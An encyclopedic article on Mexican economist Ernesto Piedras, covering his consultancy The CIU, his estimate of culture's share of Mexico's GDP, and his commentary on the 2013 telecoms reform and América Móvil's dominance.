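# Ernesto Piedras: Mexican economist and director of The Competitive Intelligence Unit

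## Education, career and the telecoms market Piedras studies

Ernesto Piedras Feria is a Mexican economist who directs The Competitive Intelligence Unit (The CIU), a Mexico City consultancy on telecoms and digital markets. Reporters in Mexico and abroad ask him about competition in the country's telephone business, especially about América Móvil, which Carlos Slim and his family control. People in cultural policy are more likely to know him for his book *¿Cuánto vale la cultura?* ("How much is culture worth?"), an early estimate of what culture contributes to Mexico's economy.

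### Training, teaching and advisory posts

The most detailed outline of Piedras's career is a speaker's biography in Gobierno de Jalisco's *4to Congreso Internacional sobre Industrias Culturales y Creativas*, the guest list for a congress on the cultural and creative industries. The list is undated, but other entries mention events of 2018, so it dates from that year or later. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this one is better evidence of how Piedras presented his career than of what it left out.

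Piedras studied economics at ITAM (Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México), a private university in Mexico City, and then did postgraduate study at the London School of Economics. The biography doesn't give dates for either, or the subject or degree for the London course. Piedras began teaching undergraduate and master's students in 1997, and has since held posts at institutions including ITAM, the University of Guadalajara and CIDE (Centro de Investigación y Docencia Económicas), a public research and teaching centre for economics. The order and length of these posts are unclear.

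Piedras has also worked as a consultant to UNESCO, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the Organization of Ibero-American States (OEI), which promotes cooperation in education, science and culture among Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries. Gobierno de Jalisco lists no projects or dates for this work. All three roles relate to his work on culture rather than telecoms. *¿Cuánto vale la cultura?* is clearly relevant to WIPO because it measured the industries that copyright protects.

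Piedras's advisory posts were also in culture. At the time of the congress, he sat on the advisory council of the Secretaría de Cultura, the culture ministry, and on a citizens' council for Radio Educación, a station that the education ministry runs. He had earlier belonged to the council that drafted a bill for a general law on culture. This was probably around 2017, the date given for similar drafting work in the entry for another speaker, the anthropologist Lucina Jiménez.

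Piedras worked on two books with Néstor García Canclini, a scholar of Latin American culture. *Economía y Cultura en México. Apuntes de una agenda en construcción* mentions the first, a 2006 volume on cultural industries and Mexico's development. The second, *Jóvenes creativos* (2013), covers the strategies and networks of young people in creative work.

### The CIU and Nomismæ Consulting

Piedras's biography from the Jalisco congress presents him as director general of Nomismæ Consulting and does not mention The CIU. According to the biography, Nomismæ analyses the economics of the cultural industries, helps national, state and municipal governments put policies into practice, and designs cultural observatories and satellite accounts (official statistics that measure culture's share of the economy). It also analyses telecoms markets and their regulation.

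That last item is also The CIU's main business, and it is unclear how the two firms are related. *Quienes somos*, The CIU's short description of itself, does not mention Nomismæ. They could be sister companies, or two names for much the same practice, with one serving culture ministries and the other telephone companies. Since both work on telecoms, a clean division of labour is a little less likely, but neither text is conclusive. *Quienes somos* also gives no founding date and names no founder, so it does not confirm that Piedras set the firm up.

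The Competitive Intelligence Unit (The CIU) offers strategic consulting, market research and market sizing, which it calls *dimensionamiento*. It specialises in Latin America and has long experience in telecoms, broadcasting, infrastructure and technology. According to its *Términos y condiciones*, the firm is an S.C., or *sociedad civil*, a kind of partnership that Mexican professional practices often use. The terms also cover research documents sold through the firm's website. Buyers may keep the data on one computer and need written permission to reproduce any part of it in another report.

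The CIU lists market studies on prepaid and contract mobile service, the rate at which customers leave an operator, average revenue per user, phone masts, smartphones, pay television, video games and online shopping. Its regulatory work includes valuing telecoms licences, estimating the economic effect of regulations, helping with performance audits of regulators, and analysing how regulators enforce the special rules that bind dominant companies. The firm also supplies economic experts for trials over public tenders and interconnection fees, which operators pay one another for completing calls.

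In the press, Piedras comments on the same rules and fees on which The CIU sells advice and testimony. The catalogue lists no clients, so readers cannot tell from it whether The CIU has worked for América Móvil, its rivals, a regulator or some mixture of them. The omission is not evidence of bias, but knowing the clients would help readers judge his comments.

Only individual studies show how the firm gathers its data. *TV de paga en México*, a working paper by The CIU on pay television, compares the average price of basic packages in selected Latin American countries, adjusted for purchasing power. Mexico's was the lowest, at $26.30, though that ranking depends a good deal on which countries are included. *The Competitive Intelligence Unit The CIU*, Milenio's collection of stories about the firm, reports that The CIU compared the figures the mobile operators Telcel and Movistar gave the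 stock exchange with those they gave the regulator, and found differences of 25%. The firm has also studied which generations in Mexico know and use artificial intelligence, presumably through a survey.

Some of the staff are also known publicly. Radamés Camargo, an ITAM economist like Piedras, manages the firm's analysis and, according to Infochannel's *Radamés Camargo*, also coordinates its media relations. The press has also quoted Fernando Esquivel, another analyst. A 2020 conference profile, Informa Tech's *CIU*, describes an interdisciplinary team that covers markets, technology and regulation together, though the wording reads like the firm's own.

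Sources give Piedras different titles. In the press quotations on The CIU's website, the *Financial Times* and *The New York Times* call him director general, the BBC calls him director and *El País* calls him a consultant. Other sources use president and CEO. The differences probably reflect translation and house style more than changes of job. *Milenio* also calls a colleague, Gonzalo Rojon, director of the firm, so "director" alone does not show who is in charge.

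In September 2026, The CIU was still publishing pieces in its *Comunicados de prensa* on video games, proposed 2027 fees for radio spectrum, and customers who keep their number when they change operator. Piedras's newspaper columns cover much the same subjects.

### Telmex, América Móvil and the rules of the market

Much of this work goes back to the Mexican government's privatisation of Telmex (Teléfonos de México) in 1990. Telmex had been the national telephone company since 1947, and the state had controlled it since 1972, when it bought slightly more than half of the voting shares. *MultiMexicans in the Telecommunications Industry* (Cuervo-Cazurra and Montoya, 2018) describes poor service by the mid-1980s, with prohibitive charges for long-distance calls and new connections, long waits for a line and many lines that did not work. Meanwhile, the government was spending the proceeds of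 telephone taxes on unrelated programmes.

In 1990 the Mexican government sold control of Telmex to a consortium led by Grupo Carso, Slim's conglomerate, with Southwestern Bell of the United States and France Télécom as minority partners. Carso paid half of the US$1.76 billion price for 10% of the equity, and the two foreign companies together paid the other half for another 10%. That 20% was enough for control because many of Telmex's shares did not carry full voting rights. The privatisation as a whole brought the treasury US$6 billion.

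The government could have split Telmex into regional monopolies or divided it by line of business instead of selling it whole, according to Palacios Prieto (2011) in *Telecommunications Industry in Mexico*, a study for the think tank IMCO. Officials kept the company together because a large company might one day compete abroad, a sale without a break-up would be quicker, and Telmex was worth more in one piece. The higher value benefited the treasury, but the sale hurt competition because the buyers got the only telephone network that covered the country.

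Telmex's new owners had to increase its lines by at least 12% a year from 1990 to 1994, bring basic service to every town of more than 5,000 people, keep basic charges under a cap and prepare the network for connection with future competitors. In exchange, Telmex kept its monopoly on long-distance calls for seven years, according to Cuervo-Cazurra and Montoya, or until 1996, according to Palacios Prieto. The price cap was hard to enforce because officials struggled to establish the company's costs. The licence also barred Telmex from selling television, which became a grievance once telephone lines could carry video.

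Mobile telephony also began on uneven terms. The government divided the country into nine regions and planned two licences for each. Telcel, the mobile company in the Telmex group, received a licence in all nine, while its early competitors each got only regional ones. Telcel then did well with prepaid cards, which suited low-income customers who could not commit to a monthly bill. By 2000 it had about 9 million of the country's 12 million mobile subscribers. Telmex spun off its mobile business that year as América Móvil, which expanded across Latin America. In 2010 América Móvil bought the holding company that controlled Telmex, which brought the fixed and mobile networks back into one group.

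By this time, a 1995 telecoms law had opened every part of the market to competitors, but it had only a modest effect on market shares. The table shows América Móvil's share of each service in Mexico before and after the 2013 reform.

| Service | About 2010 (Palacios Prieto) | Second quarter of 2015 (Cuervo-Cazurra and Montoya) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile telephony | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| Fixed telephony | 79.9% | 62.7% |
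| Broadband | 74.0% | 62.8% |

The two columns come from different data, so small differences between them mean little. The drop in fixed lines is too large to be due to the different data, and mobile hardly changed.

The market grew despite its high concentration, with mobile lines in Mexico rising from about 14 million in 2000 to 91 million in 2010. Prices also fell. Palacios Prieto cites an International Telecommunication Union figure of almost 53% for voice, data and video services between 2008 and 2009 alone. Critics complained that customers still paid more and got less than they would have in a competitive market. A 2012 OECD review estimated the loss at 1.8% of Mexico's GDP a year between 2005 and 2009.

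Part of the explanation is the interconnection rate, which one operator pays another to complete a call or message on the other's network. When a Movistar customer calls a Telcel customer, Movistar pays Telcel for each minute. The 1995 law made interconnection compulsory but left the companies to negotiate the rate unless one of them had substantial market power.

A high interconnection rate hurts small operators most because a larger share of their customers' calls end on other networks. Suppose that people call one another without regard to network. With the mobile shares of about 2010, about 78 of every 100 calls by customers of Movistar, which had 21.7% of the market, would end on another network and incur the charge. For Telcel customers, the number would be about 30. Telcel could therefore sell cheap calls to most of the phones in Mexico without paying another operator, while a rival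 that cut its prices below the interconnection rate would lose money on most of the extra calls its customers made. The rival also collects the charge on incoming calls, but cutting its own prices does not increase the number of those calls. Cuervo-Cazurra and Montoya reach the same conclusion about Telmex, whose competitors could not lower their prices because interconnection cost too much.

The 2013 reform addressed this by creating a legal category, the preponderant operator. This is a company with more than half of the telecoms or broadcasting sector, measured by users, subscribers, audience, traffic or network capacity. Because the test is based on size, the regulator does not have to prove that the company has abused its position. In 2014 the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones (IFT), the autonomous regulator that the reform created, declared América Móvil preponderant in telecoms.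 Mexico has since replaced the IFT with the Comisión Reguladora de Telecomunicaciones (CRT).

Asymmetric regulation means extra rules that bind a preponderant operator but not its competitors. Palacios Prieto, who wrote before the reform, uses "asymmetric" more loosely, for any difference between one company's licence and another's. In that sense, Mexican regulation had been asymmetric since the privatisation, sometimes to América Móvil's disadvantage and sometimes to its advantage. Telmex could not sell television, but Telcel had the only national set of mobile licences.

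The special rules for América Móvil are meant to give its rivals time to catch up, which raises the question of when the rules should end. Piedras has argued in the trade press that they should be temporary. He points to the United Kingdom and the United States, which he says moved to ordinary supervision of competition after 10 to 12 years. He wants the regulator to review the measures promptly, strengthen them and apply them without delay, rather than end them early, so that the market eventually no longer needs them.

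## Measuring what culture adds to Mexico's economy

A decade before the telecoms reform, Piedras was studying how much of Mexico's output comes from books, music, film and other creative work. Mexico had no official figure at the time. INEGI, the national statistics institute, collected data on many of the businesses involved but did not combine the data into a total for a single sector.

### How *¿Cuánto vale la cultura?* came about

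Reyes Godínez (2016), in *Economía y Cultura en México*, traces Mexican interest in the subject to a 2003 seminar in Mexico City, where specialists from several countries discussed how to build cultural indicators. *¿Cuánto vale la cultura?* followed in 2004. Piedras also dates it to 2004 in his own bibliography, although the Jalisco congress biography gives 2005.

Four organisations commissioned the study: a composers' society and a writers' society that manage their members' rights, the publishers' chamber, and Conaculta, then the federal arts council. *The Economic Contribution of Copyright-Based Industries in Mexico* (Márquez-Mees, Ruiz Funes and Yaber, 2006), a second estimate, commissioned by WIPO, lists these sponsors. All four could use a large number to argue for public money or stronger copyright enforcement. This makes an independent check of Piedras's result more valuable, though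 it is no reason to reject the result.

### The method, step by step

Piedras followed WIPO's manual, the *Guía para determinar la contribución económica de las industrias* (2003). WIPO published it because official statistics rarely show how much of an economy depends on copyright.

The first step is to list the copyright-based industries and sort them into four groups by how much they depend on protected works. Piedras added a fifth item, the shadow economy, to cover informal and illegal production that official estimates miss. The table shows the results that Piedras took from the book for *Industrias y patrimonio cultural en el desarrollo económico de México* (2006).

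| Group | What it covers | Share of GDP, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Industries that mainly create, produce or distribute protected works, such as publishing, music, film, broadcasting and software | 3.27% |
| Interdependent | Makers and sellers of the equipment people need to create or use those works, such as television sets | 1.41% |
| Partial | Industries in which only some of the activity involves protected works, such as furniture with original designs | 0.57% |
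| Non-dedicated support | Businesses that distribute protected works along with much else, such as haulage companies | 0.45% |
| Shadow economy | Informal and illegal production | 1.0% |
| Total | | 6.7% |

To find these industries in the official data, Piedras used INEGI's economic census for 1998 and two standard classifications of economic activity, one Mexican and one North American. Neither has a single heading for culture, so the analyst has to pick out each class by hand. Núñez de la Peña (2022) points out in *Once miradas económicas a la cultura* that the North American system puts record companies under mass media and museums under leisure services. The census appears only every five years, so Piedras relied on smaller INEGI surveys for the years between.

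The analyst then works out how much of each industry's value added to attribute to copyright. Value added is sales minus the goods and services bought from other firms, so using it avoids counting the same paper at the mill and again in the price of the book. Core industries count in full. For industries that depend only partly on copyright, the analyst applies a percentage called the copyright factor.

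In an invented example, an economy has a GDP of 2,000. A publisher sells books for 100 and spends 40 on paper and printing, so it adds 60 in value, all of which counts. A furniture maker adds 400, and the analyst credits 5% of that, or 20, to protected designs. A haulage company adds 1,000, and the analyst credits 2% of that, also 20, to carrying books and records. Copyright-based industries then contribute 100, or 5% of GDP. If the haulage factor were 6% instead of 2%, their share would be 7%. A small change in the factor for a large industry can therefore affect the result more than a large change in publishing. Piedras's article does not list the factors behind the 6.7%, so readers of the article alone cannot test how sensitive the figure is to them.

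Piedras calculated culture's share of jobs in the same way, counting workers instead of value added. He arrived at 3.6% of the economically active population, about 1.5 million people. For trade, he compared exports with imports and found a surplus in culture, while Mexico as a whole ran a deficit.

Culture, at 6.7% of GDP, ranked fourth among the sectors Piedras compared, behind the maquiladoras (export assembly plants) at 12.5%, oil at 10% and tourism at 8.5%. All three had a specialised government body, favourable tax treatment and large budgets, and he asked how culture would perform with similar support. The ranking somewhat overstates culture's relative size because its total includes parts of other industries and the shadow economy. Piedras put the overlap with tourism at 1.7% of GDP. Culture would probably have ranked lower if only its core industries were counted.

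### From cultural to creative industries

In 2008 Piedras, in *Economía cultural y economía creativa*, a short article for the magazine *Este País*, turned to the question of what should be on the list in the first place. He distinguished four overlapping categories:

- Cultural industries produce and distribute goods and services that carry cultural expression, whatever their commercial value. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who coined the term, had music, publishing and film in mind, and thought mass production made culture more standardised and its audience more passive.
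- Entertainment industries reach their public mainly through the mass media. This category, which Piedras associates with the United States, includes sporting events.
- Copyright-based industries are a legal category: what matters is whether the law gives creators rights over the work.
- Creative industries start from individual creativity, skill and talent, and can generate wealth and jobs through intellectual property. The British government introduced this definition in the late 1990s.

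Piedras treats the cultural industries as a subset of the creative industries. Both start from creativity, which the cultural industries turn into symbolic content, such as songs and novels. The creative industries also include design, technology and software. He urged Mexico to move quickly from the cultural category to the broader creative one, in both concept and practice, to use the sector's full potential and keep up with the leading countries. To support this move, he wanted clear, stable rules and policies that parties and interest groups could not use for their own ends.

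Piedras doesn't estimate what Mexico would gain from the change or say which policies would differ under the new label. A wider category raises the measured share of GDP even if nobody produces anything more. The wider category may still be useful if, for example, a ministry that supports film has no programme for video games, but that would need a separate argument.

The book already went somewhat beyond culture in the narrow sense, because copyright also protects software. In 2006 Piedras acknowledged that he used "cultural industries" and "creativity-based economy" interchangeably, although they mean different things. This loose usage matters when comparing the 6.7% with other figures.

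### Testing the estimate

The closest check on Piedras's estimate is the study for WIPO by Márquez-Mees and colleagues, which used the same manual and also drew on INEGI's data. It put copyright-based industries at 4.77% of GDP in 2003, almost two percentage points below his figure. Adjusting for scope and year removes much of the gap. The study had no separate item for the shadow economy, and without that item Piedras's total is 5.7%. The study also found that these industries had grown by 0.73% a year since 1998, against 2.5% for the whole economy. Those rates imply a share of about 5.2% in 1998, half a point below Piedras's adjusted total.

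The two studies agree much less on the makeup of the total than on the total itself. Core industries account for 57% of Piedras's figure without the shadow economy, but Márquez-Mees and colleagues put the core share at 26% in 1998. The two teams evidently grouped industries differently, so the total deserves more trust than the breakdown.

Piedras concluded that culture was highly productive because 3.6% of the workforce produced 6.7% of GDP. Márquez-Mees and colleagues reported 11.01% of jobs and 4.77% of GDP, which suggests the opposite. The conflict comes mostly from the denominators. Piedras divided cultural jobs by the number of people working or looking for work, while the second study divided them by the much smaller number of jobs in the economic census, which leaves out farming. The second study's 1.79 million cultural jobs would be a little over 4% of Piedras's denominator. Output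 per worker would then be close to the national average, so the claim of high productivity is less well supported than the job count.

Neither total is unusual internationally. A WIPO study of 30 countries found that copyright industries contributed an average of 5.4% of GDP, according to IIPI's *New Study Finds Copyright Industries Significant Contributors to National Economies*.

INEGI's figure is much lower. Mexico's first cultural satellite account, which INEGI and Conaculta published in 2014, put culture at 2.7% of GDP in 2011, as Reyes Godínez reports. Piedras had been calling for such an account since 2004, citing Colombia's as a model, and Márquez-Mees and colleagues made the same recommendation in 2006.

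A year later, the think tank IMCO compared the estimates in a 2015 presentation, *Industrias creativas y obra protegida*, which lists 2.5% for INEGI and 6.5% for Piedras. IMCO labels the second figure "EIU", probably a slip for The CIU, and does not explain why it differs from the book's 6.7%. In the slide's heading, IMCO describes the results of the various studies as similar, although Piedras's figure is more than twice INEGI's.

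| Estimate | Year measured | What it counts | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piedras | 1998 | Copyright-based industries and the shadow economy | 6.7% |
| Márquez-Mees and colleagues | 2003 | Copyright-based industries | 4.77% |
| INEGI, in Reyes Godínez | 2011 | Cultural satellite account | 2.7% |
| IMCO | Up to 2015 | Creative industries | 4.5% |
| IMCO | 1991–2015 | Creative industries and their distribution network | 6.7% |

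The IMCO estimate that includes distribution is more than two percentage points higher than the one that doesn't. Estimates for the United States also depend on which industries are counted. Piedras, using a report on copyright industries, puts U.S. cultural industries at 8.2% of GDP, while IMCO puts U.S. creative industries at 3.5%.

INEGI's *Cuenta Satélite de la Cultura de México* (2025) covers 116 classes of activity in three parts: production for the market, public spending on culture, and cultural production by households. Removing the interdependent, partial, support and shadow items from Piedras's total leaves 3.27%. By this calculation, differences in coverage explain up to 3.4 percentage points of the roughly four-point gap between Piedras's estimate and INEGI's.

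That is an upper limit, because INEGI also counts some of what the subtraction removes, including audio equipment and street sales of discs and books. The satellite account also includes things that copyright does not cover, such as archaeological sites, nature reserves and volunteers' work at festivals. Households and public spending together made up 0.6 percentage points of the 2.8% that INEGI reported for 2024. The rest of the gap probably reflects software, different years and different data sources. Coverage therefore explains most of the gap, but the two figures would not match exactly even if they covered the same activities and goods.

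The official figure has also changed with revisions. Núñez de la Peña cites a later version of the satellite account in which culture's share was at least 3.1% every year from 2008 to 2019, including 2011, for which the first account had given 2.7%.

In 2025, the latest year with figures, culture contributed 913,088 million pesos, or 2.72% of GDP, according to El Economista's *PIB cultural de México creció 1.7%, pero la industria audiovisual cayó 6.7%* (2026). Crafts were the largest area, with 18.9% of the cultural total. Culture grew faster than the whole economy, which grew 0.6%. It also provided 1,443,403 jobs, 3.5% of the national total, according to El Economista's *La cultura crece más que la economía mexicana* (2026). That share is close to Piedras's 3.6% for 1998, though the two figures cover different lists of industries.

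INEGI's figure is the better one to quote for claims about culture in the ordinary sense. Piedras's 6.7% is a reasonable estimate of the broader part of the economy that depends on copyright, with an allowance for informal and illegal production.

### Output and the value of culture

Ruth Towse, a cultural economist, warns that people can easily exaggerate what the creative industries contribute. According to Núñez de la Peña, Towse considers the list of industries the basic problem, because including more industries raises the estimate.

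Françoise Benhamou, a French economist of culture, objects to the purpose of such figures. Reyes Godínez quotes her argument that in the Renaissance, economic growth paid for palaces and works of art, whereas governments now expect culture to produce the growth. Artists who ask for a subsidy have to promise jobs, which puts culture in competition with other investments that may create more jobs. Benhamou accepts that cultural spending has economic effects, but thinks judging it by those effects alone is dangerous.

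Piedras agrees with much of this. In 2006 he wrote that heritage matters more in the long run for welfare, through its cultural, educational and social effects, than for growth. GDP records the income a monument brings in each year, but not the monument's own value. He also warned that private investors ignore social benefits such as cohesion, and may standardise a tradition to sell more of it. In a lecture reported by Yucatán Ahora, he said he never sought to commodify culture, only to give it its real value.

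This answers the charge that he sees culture only as a business, but his case for public money has a weakness. Piedras recommended spending the equivalent of 1% of GDP on culture and cited the sector's size in support. Yet he also wrote that music, crafts and the other cultural industries are mostly profitable without help, while heritage needs state support. The 6.7% figure mainly measures the profitable industries, so the argument about social benefits is a better one for funding heritage.

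National totals also show little about how people make a living from creative work. *Jóvenes creativos*, Piedras's 2013 book with García Canclini, looks at how young people create jobs for themselves and find a niche. *¿Jóvenes, techsetters, emprendedores o creativos?* (García Canclini, 2014) describes related research in Mexico City between 2010 and 2013, which used observation and long interviews with young visual artists, independent publishers and musicians.

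Many of them moved between short projects, often without contracts. An artist might live on a grant, then teach, then design film sets, with gaps in income between jobs. The researchers recruited people by asking participants to suggest others, which suits a study of networks but cannot show how common these conditions are. García Canclini noted that Mexico had no census of artists or musicians that could answer that question.

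## Commentary on the telecoms reform, to 2017

By early 2010, reporters were quoting Piedras on a fight between Mexico's telephone and television companies. Each side wanted to sell telephone, internet and television together, which meant entering the other's market. In a wire story that Banderas News republished, Piedras said "This fight is nowhere near over" and thought that Televisa, the largest broadcaster, might buy more telecoms businesses.

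Televisa and its rival TV Azteca complained to the competition commission about what Slim's companies charged to connect to their networks. Slim in turn accused the broadcasters of monopolistic practices, according to Benton's *Mexican Phone, TV Firms Raise Ante*. "It's total war," Piedras told the *Financial Times*. The CIU's website reproduces the quotation without a date, but it is probably from 2011. *Billionaires vie for Mexico's telecom market* (Los Angeles Times, May 2011) covered the same contest between Slim, Televisa's Emilio Azcárraga and TV Azteca's Ricardo Salinas Pliego, who also had the mobile operator Iusacell.

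In an interview in Nearshore Americas' *Nearshore ICT*, Piedras said Mexico had the most expensive telecoms in the OECD, despite its relatively low incomes. The interview is undated, but its count of 98.7 million mobile lines suggests it took place around 2012. América Móvil and Movistar had about 90% of the market but made only about 40% of the investment, and Piedras said they announced generous plans every year without carrying them out.

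He blamed weak competition and weak regulators. He said the main telecoms companies had controlled the authorities in the past, and that officials had since become more independent but still lacked "teeth". The competition commission, for example, had just dropped a $1 billion fine against América Móvil. Some of the interview's figures are unreliable. Its shares of mobile lines for Telcel (70%) and Movistar (35%) add up to more than 100%. The OECD's second review of the Mexican sector (2017) puts Movistar's share at 19% in 2012.

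### What changed in 2013 and 2014

President Enrique Peña Nieto signed the constitutional reform on 10 June 2013. Its purpose was to break América Móvil's near-monopoly, according to an article from *The Economist* in *La Jornada* (2013).

The reform gave the new IFT power over both regulation and competition in telecoms and broadcasting. Under the old system, the OECD explains, the regulator gave an opinion, which the communications ministry could ignore after running its own inquiry. Companies could also have the courts suspend a decision while they challenged it. After the reform, they could still challenge decisions in specialised courts, but the IFT's decisions stayed in force in the meantime. The reform also ended the limits on foreign ownership of telecoms companies.

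Two of Piedras's undated remarks fit this period. He told *The New York Times* that the biggest change was in the authorities' attitude to Slim's empire, and that this was "the first time Slim does not have a copy of all the keys". He described to *El País* what he called the biggest show of force on competition in Mexico in more than 20 years.

On 6 March 2014, the IFT ruled that América Móvil was preponderant. That ruling and a telecoms law passed later that year placed special obligations on the company. Two years later, the IFT asked for comments on how well these obligations were working. Piedras Feria (2016) went through the main rules one by one in *Formato para participar en la consulta pública*.

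| Rule for América Móvil | Intended effect | Piedras's assessment in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Same price for calls inside and outside its network | Customers no longer gain by joining the largest network | Working |
| No charge for roaming within Mexico | Cheaper calls away from home | Working, with savings of up to 3 billion pesos a year |
| No interconnection charge for rivals' calls to its network | Rivals can cut their prices | Weakened by a cut in what América Móvil pays them |
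| Sharing of masts, ducts and similar infrastructure | Rivals can extend coverage at lower cost | Terms published without prices |
| Local-loop unbundling: renting out the last stretch of line to the customer | Rivals can serve homes without building their own line | Delayed |
| Unlocking of handsets | Customers can keep their phone when they switch | Customers still reported obstacles |

Piedras expected lower prices because the rules would reduce rivals' costs and make it easier for customers to switch companies. On interconnection, he cited the economist Jean Tirole, who had shown that a large operator free to negotiate the rate can set it high enough to shut out a small one. He also cited Martin Peitz, who argued that customers may avoid a new company for fear that it will fail. Rules that help it survive can therefore make people more willing to switch.

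The argument about investment was similar. If a new company can share masts and ducts, it needs less money to start and can reach more customers, so more companies will find it worth investing. The effect on América Móvil's own investment is less clear, because it has less reason to build lines it must rent to competitors.

### AT&T's entry and the investment question

The American operator AT&T bought Iusacell for $2.5 billion in January 2015 and Nextel's Mexican business for $1.875 billion, less debt, later that year. According to the OECD, AT&T named the reform as a key reason for entering Mexico.

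AT&T then stopped charging extra for calls to the United States. Piedras told *The Economist* that this had contributed to a further 1.9% fall in prices between May and August 2015, because Telcel and others had to make similar offers. Competitors plausibly did react, but a fall over four months doesn't show how much was due to AT&T. According to the OECD, another cause was that the 2014 law abolished charges for domestic long-distance calls and fixed-line operators began adding international minutes to their packages at about the same time. In TVyVideo's *What happened after 4 years of the telecommunications reform?*, written around 2017, Piedras instead attributed the end of charges for calls to the United States, Canada and Europe to technology and lower costs.

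Piedras also told BBC Mundo that competition in Mexico was still very limited, despite the growth of an American company, evidently AT&T.

In 2015 AT&T planned to invest $3 billion in Mexico over three years, and América Móvil responded with a plan for $6 billion. Piedras thought América Móvil would benefit from investing more. But he warned in BNamericas' *América Móvil should focus investments on Mexico* that a reform meant to limit the company's operations at home could push it to "leave Mexico unattended". The CIU calculated that América Móvil invested five times as much in Brazil, where it had less than 25% of the market, as in Mexico, where it had 70%.

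That comparison only weakly supports the warning. Around 2012, before the reform, Piedras had already complained of low investment by the largest operators, so the new limits could at most have made an existing problem worse. In another comparison, The CIU put AT&T's $3 billion at 37% of its 2014 revenue, which cannot be right for the whole group, whose revenue was more than $100 billion.

Later evidence is also inconclusive. In February 2016 América Móvil announced an investment cut of up to 25% across all its countries, not just Mexico, according to The Standard CIO's *América Móvil reducirá inversiones en 2016* (2016). For the Mexican sector as a whole, the OECD reports that annual investment rose from $12.33 per person in 2013 to $16.28 in 2015, slightly above the OECD average. This suggests that the reform did not reduce total investment, though América Móvil's spending in Mexico could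 have fallen.

Foreign investment is a less useful measure. Piedras counted $3.578 billion of it in 2015 and 2016 among the reform's direct results. AT&T's two purchases probably account for much of that money, and they changed the ownership of existing networks without adding new ones.

### Did América Móvil lose ground?

In the 2016 submission, Piedras concluded that the special rules had barely changed competition. The table compares his figures, which cover the first two years after the ruling, with the OECD's, which use IFT data and start before the reform.

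| América Móvil's share | Piedras Feria, first quarters of 2014 and 2016 | OECD, 2012 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile lines | 70.6% to 68.9% | 69.9% to 64.9% |
| Mobile revenue | 73.0% to 72.8% | – |
| Mobile broadband | – | 83.8% to 71.8% |
| Fixed telephony | 70.1% to 68.4% | 69.1% to 63.2% |
| Fixed broadband | 54.3% to 50.1% | 67.1% to 57.5% |
| Fixed revenue | 80.5% to 80.9% | – |

Piedras noted that even these small falls were partly an accounting effect. In early 2015 América Móvil changed how it counted active customers, which removed 757,000 fixed connections, mostly broadband, in one quarter. The OECD's larger declines cover a longer period, and the gap between the two sets of broadband figures shows that they don't count quite the same thing. América Móvil has more than half of every market in the table in both sources.

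The CIU later told *Forbes* that América Móvil had 60.8% of the market in the third quarter of 2016, only 0.7% less than in the second quarter of 2013, and called the concentration "persistent and excessive". It is unclear from the quotation what the share measures. The share is well below the "vicinity of 70%" in Piedras's submission a few months earlier, and it changed much less than the OECD's shares of subscriptions. A share of revenue that included pay television, which América Móvil could not sell in Mexico, would explain both differences, but this is a guess. The 60.8% is not enough on its own to show that rivals gained no customers.

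Piedras blamed poor enforcement for the slow change and criticised the IFT as well as América Móvil. His main example was the rate that América Móvil pays when its customers call other networks. The IFT had cut it by 38.7% in two years, to 0.19 pesos a minute, and Piedras argued that this cancelled out part of the benefit rivals got from connecting calls to América Móvil's network for free. The cut did reduce rivals' income, but the OECD describes these rates as based on cost, so they were not meant as a subsidy. Piedras did not consider whether costs had fallen.

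Market share may also be the wrong test. If América Móvil cuts its prices to keep its customers, they benefit even though its share stays the same. Piedras's best answer is that such gains may not last. AT&T's Mexican business, AT&T Comercialización Móvil (2016), argued to the IFT that the dominant company can match low prices until its rivals give up, and then win back the share it lost. AT&T had an obvious interest in keeping the rules, but the risk is real if competitors cannot earn a return on their investment.

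### Prices, phone use and the effect of the reform

Around 2017, Piedras was more positive about prices than he had been about market shares. In the TVyVideo text, he reported that communications prices had fallen 29.0% between the second quarter of 2013 and the end of 2016. By then, the average mobile user made 377 minutes of calls a month, 60.4% more than in 2015. Text messages had risen 54.7% and mobile data 129.3%.

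The text covers four years of reform, but its figures for growth in calls, messages and data cover only one. The OECD also found that data use per mobile subscription rose 91% between 2015 and 2016, from 388 to 740 megabytes. More people were buying smartphones at the time, and they would have used more data even without a reform.

Piedras attributed the spread of smartphones to technology, but credited the reform directly with foreign investment, the end of domestic long-distance charges and part of the fall in prices. He concluded that the reform had contributed to most of the improvements "in some proportion", which he did not estimate. He also concluded that dropping the asymmetric interconnection rates would be a "counter-reform".

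Comparing Mexico with other countries helps separate the reform's effect from that of new technology, which reaches them too. The OECD priced standard packages of calls and data, adjusting for purchasing power. Between 2013 and 2016, a light user's mobile package in Mexico fell from $44.05 to $15.39 and a heavy user's from $101 to $24.93. Mexican mobile prices started above the OECD average and ended below it. A basic fixed broadband package fell only from $31.52 to $29.47 and stayed above the average. Prices fell most in the mobile market, where AT&T had arrived and the interconnection rules applied to most calls. The reform therefore probably had a substantial effect, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the special rules from that of the opening to foreign investors.

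Aradillas-López (2020), in *Estudio del Impacto Económico de la Reforma en Telecomunicaciones en México*, tried to measure the effect directly. The study models each quarter's price index from the one before:

*P*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *P*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *a* and *b* describe the usual movement of prices, and *e* is whatever else affected them that quarter. Aradillas-López estimated *a* and *b* separately for the periods before and after June 2013. He then estimated what prices would have been without the reform by applying the earlier *a* and *b* to the later period's values of *e*. By the end of 2018, actual prices were about 40% below that estimate for mobile service and 20% below it for telecoms as a whole. The savings had grown until the end of 2016 and then levelled off.

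At the start of 2017, the estimated saving for the whole sector was 18%. If that figure and Piedras's 29.0% refer to the same prices, prices would have fallen by about 13% without the reform, and the reform accounts for a little over half of the actual drop. The calculation is rough because the two figures may use different indexes.

The method attributes any change in the pattern of prices after June 2013 to the reform, even if technology caused it, and estimates the earlier pattern from only three and a half years of data. The OECD comparison makes a large effect on mobile prices more believable, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

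### Fixed networks and América Móvil's case

The slower progress in fixed service fits Piedras's complaint about unbundling. The OECD reports that an improved offer to rivals was not ready until the end of 2016, so competitors had little chance to use América Móvil's lines during the period the OECD studied.

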